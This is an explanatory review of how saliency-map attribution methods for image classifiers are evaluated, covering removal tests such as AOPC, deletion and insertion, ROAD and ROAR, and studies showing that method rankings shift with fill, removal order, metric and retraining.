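# Why evaluations of saliency maps rank attribution methods differently, and whether better imputation makes them agree

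## How saliency maps are tested and ranked

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a model's classification of it. The models are mostly neural networks, which take pixel values as input and output a probability for each class, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". An attribution method makes the map by scoring each pixel's importance to the model's output. People use the maps to find out what a model relies on. For instance, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) examines a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock.

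Attribution methods produce different maps for the same image and model, so researchers test them against each other, usually by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how the model's output changes. The resulting rankings can reverse when the evaluator changes the value that replaces the removed pixels, changes the order of removal, or retrains the model before measuring. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it. Some would retrain the model on the altered images, some would fill the gaps so that their locations can't be recognised, and some would correct the score for the effect of the fill. Others think the tests measure different things, so their rankings need not agree.

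### Why no answer key exists

A person can tell that a classifier has mislabeled a photograph by looking at the photograph, but can't tell from it which pixels the network relied on. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it. An expert could not write down a correct map without first understanding how the network decides, which is what the map is meant to show.

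After working with handwritten digits, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*, rejected hand-drawn outlines of the object as a standard for judging saliency maps. In a "3", the blank space on the left counts as evidence, because ink there would make the digit an "8". When they inverted the blank pixels with the highest scores, the model's confidence in the "3" fell fast. Comparing the map with the outline of the ink would have marked those pixels as mistakes. Photographs raise the same problem, since a model may well recognise a car partly by the road under it.

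Researchers can also judge attribution methods by axioms, which are mathematical properties that any sensible attribution should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) did so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because every experiment they could think of mixed up three sources of error: artefacts from altering the image, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. But axioms don't rule out every useless map. One that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of them, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). Researchers want to establish faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model relies on, and that requires experiments on the model itself.

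### The methods that recur

The simplest method is gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It computes how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In a linear model this is the pixel's weight. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute gradient.

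A gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Gradient times Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the pixel's exact contribution to the score in a linear model but still gives zero in this example.

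Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by means of a baseline: a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

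Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ indexes the pixel values. In the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. However, a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, so black pixels can never appear important with a black baseline, as Erion and colleagues observe in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019).

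*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient travels back through units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The method lets the signal through such a unit only if both the unit's input and the signal arriving from above are positive. The resulting maps are much cleaner, but they no longer show a true gradient.

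Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale than gradient methods, so it marks regions of an image rather than scattered points. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell and weight each grid by the average over its cells. They then add the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. In the networks they describe, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells. When the map is stretched over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

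Three more methods add random noise to the image, compute a map for each noisy copy and combine the maps. SmoothGrad averages the scores, VarGrad takes their variance, and SmoothGrad-squared, in the version that Hooker and colleagues tested, averages their squares. If four noisy copies give a pixel the scores 2, −2, 2 and −2, SmoothGrad gives 0 and the other two methods give 4. If all four copies give 2, SmoothGrad gives 2, SmoothGrad-squared 4 and VarGrad 0. This version of SmoothGrad-squared always equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the name SmoothGrad-squared for the square of the average, which ranks pixels in the same order as SmoothGrad with the signs removed.

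### The removal test

If a map is faithful, destroying the pixels it marks as important should hurt the model's output more than destroying others. A removal test turns this into a number:

1. Compute the map and sort the pixels by score.
2. Remove a share of them, starting from one end of the list.
3. Fill the gaps with some other value, because a network needs a number for every pixel.
4. Run the model on the altered image and record its output.
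5. Remove the next share and repeat, then draw the outputs as a curve against the share removed.
6. Take the area under or over the curve, and average over many images.

Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test on handwritten digits and called it pixel flipping. Their pixels ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could "remove" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels made the prediction score fall sharply, while flipping pixels with scores near zero did little. They noted that photographs would be harder, because a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

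Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, carried the test over to colour photographs. They removed patches of 9 by 9 pixels, filled them with random values, and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big) \right\rangle$$

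In this formula, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, and $L$ is the number of removals. The angle brackets mean an average over all images. In an invented example with three removals, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their sum divided by four is 0.45.

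That example removes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF). A good map makes the output fall fast, so a high AOPC is good. Researchers can also remove the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). A good map should then keep the output nearly unchanged until many pixels are gone, so a low AOPC is good. If the probability in the invented case went from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under LeRF, the AOPC would be 0.075. When papers report the area under the curve instead, a low value is good under MoRF and a high value is good under LeRF.

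The number means little without a control. Samek and colleagues compared each method with a random order of removal, and on one of their three image collections the gradient maps did worse than random. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did best on all three. This method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and several of the same researchers had helped invent it. They argued that the test did not unfairly favor it. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, a Sobel filter, which only detects edges in the image, so its map contains no information about the model.

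Many later papers use the form of the test that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, a pair of curves called deletion and insertion. Deletion sets the most important pixels to zero, step by step, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval patch of pixels restored to a plain canvas has sharp edges and can look like a balloon to the classifier. They chose zeros for deletion because blurring small regions removes too little, and a good classifier can still do well with what remains. When they compared four methods on two networks, deletion and insertion agreed on the order of the methods on each network, with their own method, RISE, first.

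Inserting the most relevant pixels first produces the same altered images as deleting the least relevant first (LeRF), but in reverse order, if both use the same fill and run to the end (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, 2022). RISE's insertion and deletion tests therefore differ in removal order as well as fill, and either could cause a disagreement between their scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces another attribution method and reports that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. It recommends deletion on the ground that the altered images stay closer to the real one.

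### What the evaluator has to choose

Two papers can both report a removal test and have done quite different things. The main choices are these:

- What fills the gaps. The dataset mean hardly changes a pixel that was already close to it. Random colours destroy more but add fine-grained noise, and blur may leave information behind. A procedure called ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses a weighted average of neighbouring pixels plus a little noise.
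- Which pixels go first, the most or the least relevant. Where a method gives negative scores, the evaluator must also decide whether "least relevant" means most negative or closest to zero.
- How large a piece to remove at each step: a pixel, a square patch, or a segment that follows the contours in the image. A single pixel in a 32 by 32 image covers about 0.1% of it, and a patch of 9 by 9 in a 224 by 224 image about 0.16%, so Tomsett and colleagues treat the two as comparable.
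- How far to go. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% of the pixels to keep the images reasonably natural, while Hooker and colleagues go up to 90%.
- What to record. The probability of the predicted class gives a score for each image, and accuracy gives one only for a whole set of images.
- Whether to keep the original model or to train a new one on the altered images, as Hooker and colleagues do in ROAR (Remove and Retrain).

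There is no obviously correct choice of fill, order, piece size or output, or of whether to retrain. Even with only two options for each, an evaluator has 32 possible tests.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

To say how far two tests agree, researchers need a measure that ignores the scale of the scores and compares only the order of the methods. Spearman's rank correlation does this. For $n$ methods without ties it is

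$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. An invented example with four methods:

| Method | Rank in test A | Rank in test B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
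| SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient saliency | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. Rank 1 must mean "best" in both tests, because correlating raw areas under the MoRF curve with raw areas under the LeRF curve gives a negative number when the tests agree.

The correlation between two tests' rankings can mislead when they compare only a few methods. With four methods, if the tests differed only in the order of the top two, the correlation would be 0.8, which sounds like strong agreement, yet they would rank different methods first. Chance alone would also produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders correlate that strongly with any given ranking.

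A test may also fail to agree with itself from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, where it shows how far different raters agree. They treat each image as a rater that puts the attribution methods in order:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings on different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image yields the same ranking, 0.5 if the rankings disagree half as much as expected by chance, and 0 if they disagree as much as expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

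Alpha therefore measures agreement across images within one test, whereas Spearman's correlation is used here to measure agreement across tests. Either can be high while the other is low. If one test ranks the methods identically on every image and another always ranks them in the opposite order, each has an alpha of 1, but the correlation between them is −1. Two tests can also agree perfectly when they average over thousands of images, even though the ranking on any single image is close to random. Their agreement would then be of little help to someone who needs to trust the map of one particular image. Alpha cannot be computed for tests that record only accuracy, such as ROAR, because they give no score for a single image.

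## How much the rankings change with the evaluation

Rankings of attribution methods can disagree in three ways that are easy to confuse. A metric, meaning any procedure that scores saliency maps, may rank the methods differently on different images. It may also rank them differently when the evaluator changes a setting, such as the fill in a removal test, which is the most common kind of metric. Finally, two metrics may produce different rankings because they compute different things. Tomsett and colleagues found all three kinds of disagreement in a single small network, and later studies measured how common they are.

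### One network, two fills and two orders

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images: gradient saliency, Gradient times Input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. The last two pass the output score back through the layers. Of these two, only DeepSHAP gives negative scores. They used a Sobel edge detector as a control. They replaced pixels one at a time, up to 100 of the 1,024 in each image, with either the dataset mean or random colours.

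In the test that removed the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), Gradient times Input won under the mean fill and DeepSHAP won under random colours. Gradient saliency and deep Taylor decomposition tied under the mean fill, but gradient saliency was ahead under random colours. In the test that removed the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), both fills gave the same order, which was the reverse of the MoRF order. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, did best, DeepSHAP came third and Gradient times Input came last.

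The reversal arises partly because the mean fill leaves edges visible. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky. Painting those areas with the mean removes little that helps identify the object, so the network's output changes little and both methods do well under LeRF. They do badly under MoRF because painting every pixel along an edge with the same value changes the edge's contrast without erasing it. Random colours break up edges more thoroughly, and both methods scored better under MoRF with that fill.

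Negative scores also affect the rankings. Gradient times Input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the LeRF test removed the most negative pixels first. Removing those pixels should raise the class's probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than removing pixels in random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or less.

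Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one network on one dataset, so their results show that such tests can be unreliable but not how often they are.

### Choosing settings to choose the winner

If changing the fill can change which method wins, an evaluator could choose a fill to favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared gradient saliency, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and KernelSHAP, which replaces random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. They removed the most relevant pixels first and took the area under the curve, so a lower score was better. They used only settings common in published work, which gave 18 combinations: three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise, and blur), and attribution scores either normalised or not.

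On the MNIST handwritten digits, gradient saliency ranked first when the fill was uniform noise, scoring 20.23 against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP (lower is better). When the fill was blur, LRP moved from last to first, scoring 19.31 against 22.96 for gradient saliency and 24.87 for KernelSHAP.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the combinations for settings that favoured one chosen method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

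| Settings | LRP | Gradient saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradient saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The search was less successful on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Gradient saliency came first on both datasets in every setting that the search selected. However, its lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet shrank from about 3% to less than 1%, which could still make a clear result doubtful.

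Evaluation settings also affect the ranking when nobody is trying to rig the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the ranking depended substantially on what filled the deleted regions and on how much of the image counted toward the score. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score overall, but Gradient Attention Rollout, which builds its map from a model's attention weights, did better when only the highest-scoring regions counted.

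Gevaert and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They ran each removal test with three fills (the dataset mean, random colours and blur) and correlated the scores. On ImageNet the correlations between fills ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and most were above 0.7. They concluded that different fills give largely the same information, and advised evaluators to choose one sensible fill instead of using many.

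But Gevaert and colleagues computed these correlations across images, not across methods. For each attribution method, they correlated its scores under one fill with its scores under another, then averaged the results over the methods. If changing the fill worsened one method's score by the same amount on every image, that method's correlation would still be 1, but the method could drop from first place to last. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the MoRF scores under the two fills correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the method, and the top-ranked method still changed.

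The same caution applies to the two orders of removal. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores that ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP, and took this spread as a sign that the two orders measure different things. Low LeRF scores are good, and they do not say whether they reversed these scores before correlating them. If they did not, the 0.77 means that DeepSHAP tended to do well under one order on the images where it did badly under the other. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the two orders, concluded that the orders are largely redundant, and suggested running only one to save time. Both papers correlated scores across images, so neither set of figures shows whether MoRF and LeRF rank the methods alike. The average scores on CIFAR-10 do allow that comparison, and there the MoRF ranking was the reverse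 of the LeRF ranking.

### From one image to the next

The ranking also varied among the images within a single test. When Tomsett and colleagues measured this variation with Krippendorff's alpha, no test reached the usual threshold of 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean fill after 100 removals, and even that owed something to the edge detector, which ranked low on image after image. The table gives alpha for the four attribution methods alone:

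| Test | Mean fill | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels removed | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels removed | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels removed | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels removed | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The last row shows a different metric, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting drop in output. All the values are low enough that the method with the best average often won't be the best for a particular image. Scores also varied with the subject of the image, and maps for frog images got better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than maps for other classes. Random colours may lower alpha under MoRF because they add randomness to the test, but they raised it under LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues could not explain why.

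Gevaert and colleagues also found low alphas for most metrics, using 256 images from each of eight datasets. Most metrics were more consistent on the small grey images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on colour photographs. The two clear exceptions to the low alphas were Impact Coverage and Max-Sensitivity. Impact Coverage tests whether the map highlights a patch pasted into the image to fool the network. Max-Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so it doesn't test faithfulness.

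Changing the dataset can also change which method wins. The attribution method DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on an image with those on a reference input. DeepSHAP builds on it by using many reference inputs, and takes much longer to run. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most of the metrics that Gevaert and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every metric. The dataset may not be the only cause, because Gevaert and colleagues used a simple network for MNIST's digits and deeper ones for the photographs in the other two datasets. Still, someone who chose DeepSHAP for MNIST because of its ImageNet results would have wasted the extra computing time.

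### Different metrics, different rankings

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested images (both photographs and medical images), three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three models for each type of data. They scored 50 examples for each of the 7,560 resulting combinations of dataset, model, method and metric. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. The others measure how stable a map is under small changes to the input, or how simple it is.

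The faithfulness metrics often ranked the methods very differently. The table shows how five of the 17 methods ranked on image data under five of the eleven metrics, where 1 is best. The occlusion method covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in output. Patch removal is the test Samek and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Patch removal | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
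|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Guided Backpropagation came second in one removal test and last in another. Integrated Gradients came first in deletion but tenth in pixel flipping, although both tests remove the highest-scoring pixels in small steps. In LATEC, each metric had its own fill and step size, so some of the disagreement between metrics may come from differences in these settings.

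Klein and colleagues measured how much each method's rank varied across the faithfulness metrics. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the standard deviation of a method's rank averaged 3.35. Fourteen of the methods work on this network, and random ranks from 1 to 14 would have a standard deviation of about 4.0. They also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On image data they did in 44% of cases on average, but the methods differed greatly. The difference was significant in all nine combinations of dataset and model for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in five for Grad-CAM, in three for Integrated Gradients and in none for Occlusion. Each test used only eleven ranks, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the ranks were random, but it does mean that one or two metrics are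 a poor basis for judging such a method.

Some of the disagreement comes from how closely a method resembles the test. Occlusion does well in patch removal because both replace a region with a fixed or random fill and measure how the output changes. It does badly in tests that remove smaller pieces because it scores whole regions and cannot single out pixels within them. Klein and colleagues also found that metrics with similar procedures tend to agree. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion correlated positively with each other, while ROAD, which was designed to avoid the distribution shift these tests cause, correlated negatively with them. If ROAD does avoid that shift, the older tests may agree partly because they share the error it causes.

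Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found much more agreement between metrics for models that read documents. They applied 13 methods and 17 metrics to four models and eight datasets, in tasks such as sorting scanned pages by type and finding the total on a receipt. AOPC and four other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly in how they ranked the methods, and a sixth correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, did not correlate with any of the others. Neither could distinguish the methods, so their lack of correlation is not evidence for a different ranking. Monotonicity gives a score of 0 or 1, and slight noise made it 0 nearly every time, while Infidelity gave almost all the methods nearly identical scores.

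Shared settings may explain part of the agreement among the others. Unlike LATEC, DocXEval removed the same pieces (whole words and image patches) and used the same fills in nearly all the metrics that remove input. The attribution methods that need a fill also used those fills. One of them was Occlusion, which works by replacing pieces of the input and came out as the most faithful method. LATEC found that this kind of similarity to the test favours a method, so Occlusion's first place may partly reflect the design of the tests. Saifullah and colleagues also found that many differences in rank were not statistically significant, so a change in order between those methods means little.

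The correlation between two metrics also depends on whether results from different datasets and models are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a new metric with five established ones. The new metric's correlation with Infidelity was 0.12 across all datasets and models, but 0.43 within a single dataset and model, the setting in which someone would choose a method. Its correlation with another metric, Faithfulness Correlation, fell from 0.63 to 0.45. A pooled figure, such as the main one in DocXEval, may therefore differ from what an evaluator would see in a particular case, although Saifullah and colleagues found largely similar patterns when they looked at each task separately.

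### Averaging the ranks

Two of these studies propose averaging ranks as a remedy. In the version by Wickstrøm and colleagues, called Mean Resilience Rank, the evaluator lists all the reasonable settings of a test, ranks the methods under each, and averages each method's ranks, so that a method can no longer win through one lucky combination of settings. In their experiments, gradient saliency won on three of the four datasets at the starting settings, but came last in the average over all settings and datasets. It scored 0.41, against 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.29 for LRP, where 0 means first place every time. It came last even on ImageNet, where it had won in every setting that the search selected, so it must have lost in many of the others.

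The remedy takes a lot of computation, because every method has to be tested under every setting. The evaluator also still has to decide beforehand which settings are reasonable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list could leave more room for manipulation. The ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison, so they don't carry over from one study to another.

Klein and colleagues rank the methods under each metric, then average each method's ranks across the metrics. To get the ranking for a metric, they take each method's median score over the 50 examples and average these medians over datasets and models. They also report the median of each method's ranks and the standard deviation, which measures how much the metrics disagreed. On image data, DeepSHAP had the best mean rank for faithfulness, 4.8, and Expected Gradients came second with 5.9. They recommend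 Expected Gradients as a first choice because it also did well on stability and on other types of data.

Klein and colleagues also report that rankings mostly carry over from one dataset to another, whereas Gevaert and colleagues conclude that they often do not. The studies may disagree because they compared different things. An average of eleven ranks varies less than any one of them, so average ranks can look stable across datasets while the rankings from individual metrics change. For some methods the average changed too. Guided Backpropagation, for example, had a mean rank of 7 on ImageNet, 11 on retinal scans and 7 on satellite images.

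Averaging over metrics also weights every metric equally, whether or not it works. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion are closely related tests, and together they get three times the weight of ROAD. If removing pixels does push images too far from what the network was trained on, all three tests share that fault and outweigh ROAD, which was designed to correct it.

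## The view that the model must be retrained on the altered images

Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion all run an existing model on images with missing pixels, which it was not trained on. If its accuracy falls, the missing pixels may have held evidence it needed. But the grey speckles or black patches that replaced them may also have caused errors, because the model was trained on clean photographs. Researchers call this mismatch between test images and training images distribution shift. Some of them conclude that a removal test means little unless the evaluator first trains a model on altered images.

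Hooker and colleagues showed that the distribution shift can cause most of the loss in accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images, but the original model couldn't use it.

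They also tried an artificial dataset for which they knew the right answer. Each example $x$ has 16 inputs, and its label $y$ depends on a hidden random number $z$:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four inputs carry information about the label. The random number $\eta$ is noise that all 16 inputs share, in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each input. Hooker and colleagues removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this order look good, but when the model was retrained, its accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

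This example supports retraining only if the goal is to find the inputs that carry information about the label. The other 12 inputs contain the shared noise, so a linear model uses them to subtract that noise from the four informative inputs. The original model's accuracy fell because it relied on those 12 inputs. A retrained model can learn another way to cancel the noise. Retraining removes the effect of unfamiliar images, but it can also hide which inputs the original model used.

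### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues built ROAR on this argument:

1. Train a model and compute a saliency map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new model from random starting weights on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
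4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the retrained model's accuracy, the better the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues used only ResNet-50 models, trained on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (food photographs). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, including random order and the Sobel edge filter. They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and replacing the rest. Together the two tests needed 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use.

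The table gives ImageNet accuracies with only 10% of the pixels left. The middle column comes from the reverse test and the last column from ROAR.

| Ranking | Highest-scoring 10% left (higher is better) | Lowest-scoring 10% left (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
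| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-squared (of the gradient) | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 53.38 | 10.41 |

In ROAR, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, except that Guided Backpropagation slightly beat it on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The three methods trailed random removal by more on the other datasets. On Birdsnap, where accuracy on the intact images was 66.65%, removing 90% of the pixels at random lowered it to 38.12%, but removing the 90% that Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered it only to 60.30%. Adding SmoothGrad made Integrated Gradients worse still, at 64.54%. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal on every dataset.

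Hooker and colleagues concluded that several popular methods find the pixels that matter no better than guessing would. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and similarly concluded from Integrated Gradients' poor score that a method can satisfy appealing axioms and still fail to find the important pixels.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can also stay high after retraining because the remaining pixels carry the same information as the removed ones, even if the original model used only the removed ones. They expected to detect such cases by removing different fractions of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

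### The sign issue

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the model must adapt to the altered images but argues that ROAR removes the wrong pixels. To do well in ROAR, a method has to find every pixel that is useful for the task, because a retrained model will use whatever is left. A map can be faithful to the original model without doing this, because that model may have ignored some useful pixels or counted others as evidence against the class it chose.

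Cai and colleagues call the second of these problems the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores remain longest. But a strongly negative pixel is often very informative, since it usually shows something that the image's class shares with another class. In their MNIST examples, removing the high-scoring pixels from a "7" leaves strokes that look like a "1", and removing them from a "9" leaves something like a "4". A retrained model can learn which digit the remaining strokes came from.

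Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 images each, and a certain shape appears in 40 images of class A and 60 of class B. At first the shape is evidence for B, so it gets positive scores in B's images and negative scores in A's. ROAR then erases the shape from B's images but leaves it in A's. Only images of A now contain the shape, so the retrained model can classify those 40 images with certainty. Cai and colleagues offer a general proof that removal makes such shared features more informative. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate only if few images belong to the other class and contain the feature, but the mechanism does not depend on this approximation.

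Even pixels that support the correct class can get negative attribution scores. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If a patch raises the raw score of the correct class from 2 to 3 and that of the only other class from 1 to 3, the probability of the correct class falls from 73% to 50%. A method that explains the probability will therefore give the patch a negative attribution score. For this reason, Cai and colleagues argue that negative attribution scores on the object itself don't show that a map is wrong.

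The results of Hooker and colleagues support part of this account. When they squared the scores before ranking the pixels, which discards the signs, all three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better. The signs can therefore explain why those methods did worse than random removal, but not why SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did so much better than the squared versions of the basic methods.

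Part of that advantage may come from the shape of the removed region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested the effect of shape with two kinds of removal that use no information about the model. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 62% after erasing a random 90% of the pixels, but 5% after erasing a single random rectangle of the same area. A large block is harder to infer from its surroundings than scattered pixels are, so a method can beat random pixel removal by a wide margin just by marking compact regions.

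Song and colleagues also blurred the maps of various methods before running ROAR. In 76 of 81 comparisons, blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement under ROAR, although blurring a map can't add information about the model. This result is less decisive than the one with rectangles, because blurring can remove noise from a map and so make its ranking of pixels more accurate.

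### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues propose several replacements for ROAR. Vertical bars in a name mean that the test ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores.

- KEAR (Keep and Retrain) removes the lowest-scoring pixels, negative ones included, and trains a new model on what remains. Higher accuracy is better. This is the reverse test that Hooker and colleagues ran.
- |ROAR| removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign and trains a new model. Lower accuracy is better.
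- KAFT (Keep and Fine-tune) removes the same pixels as KEAR but continues training the original model on 20% of the training images, instead of starting afresh.
- KAFT-C updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and uses 10% of the training images. Cai and colleagues put it at 100 times faster than KEAR.
- |RAFT-C| removes pixels as |ROAR| does and trains only the last layer.

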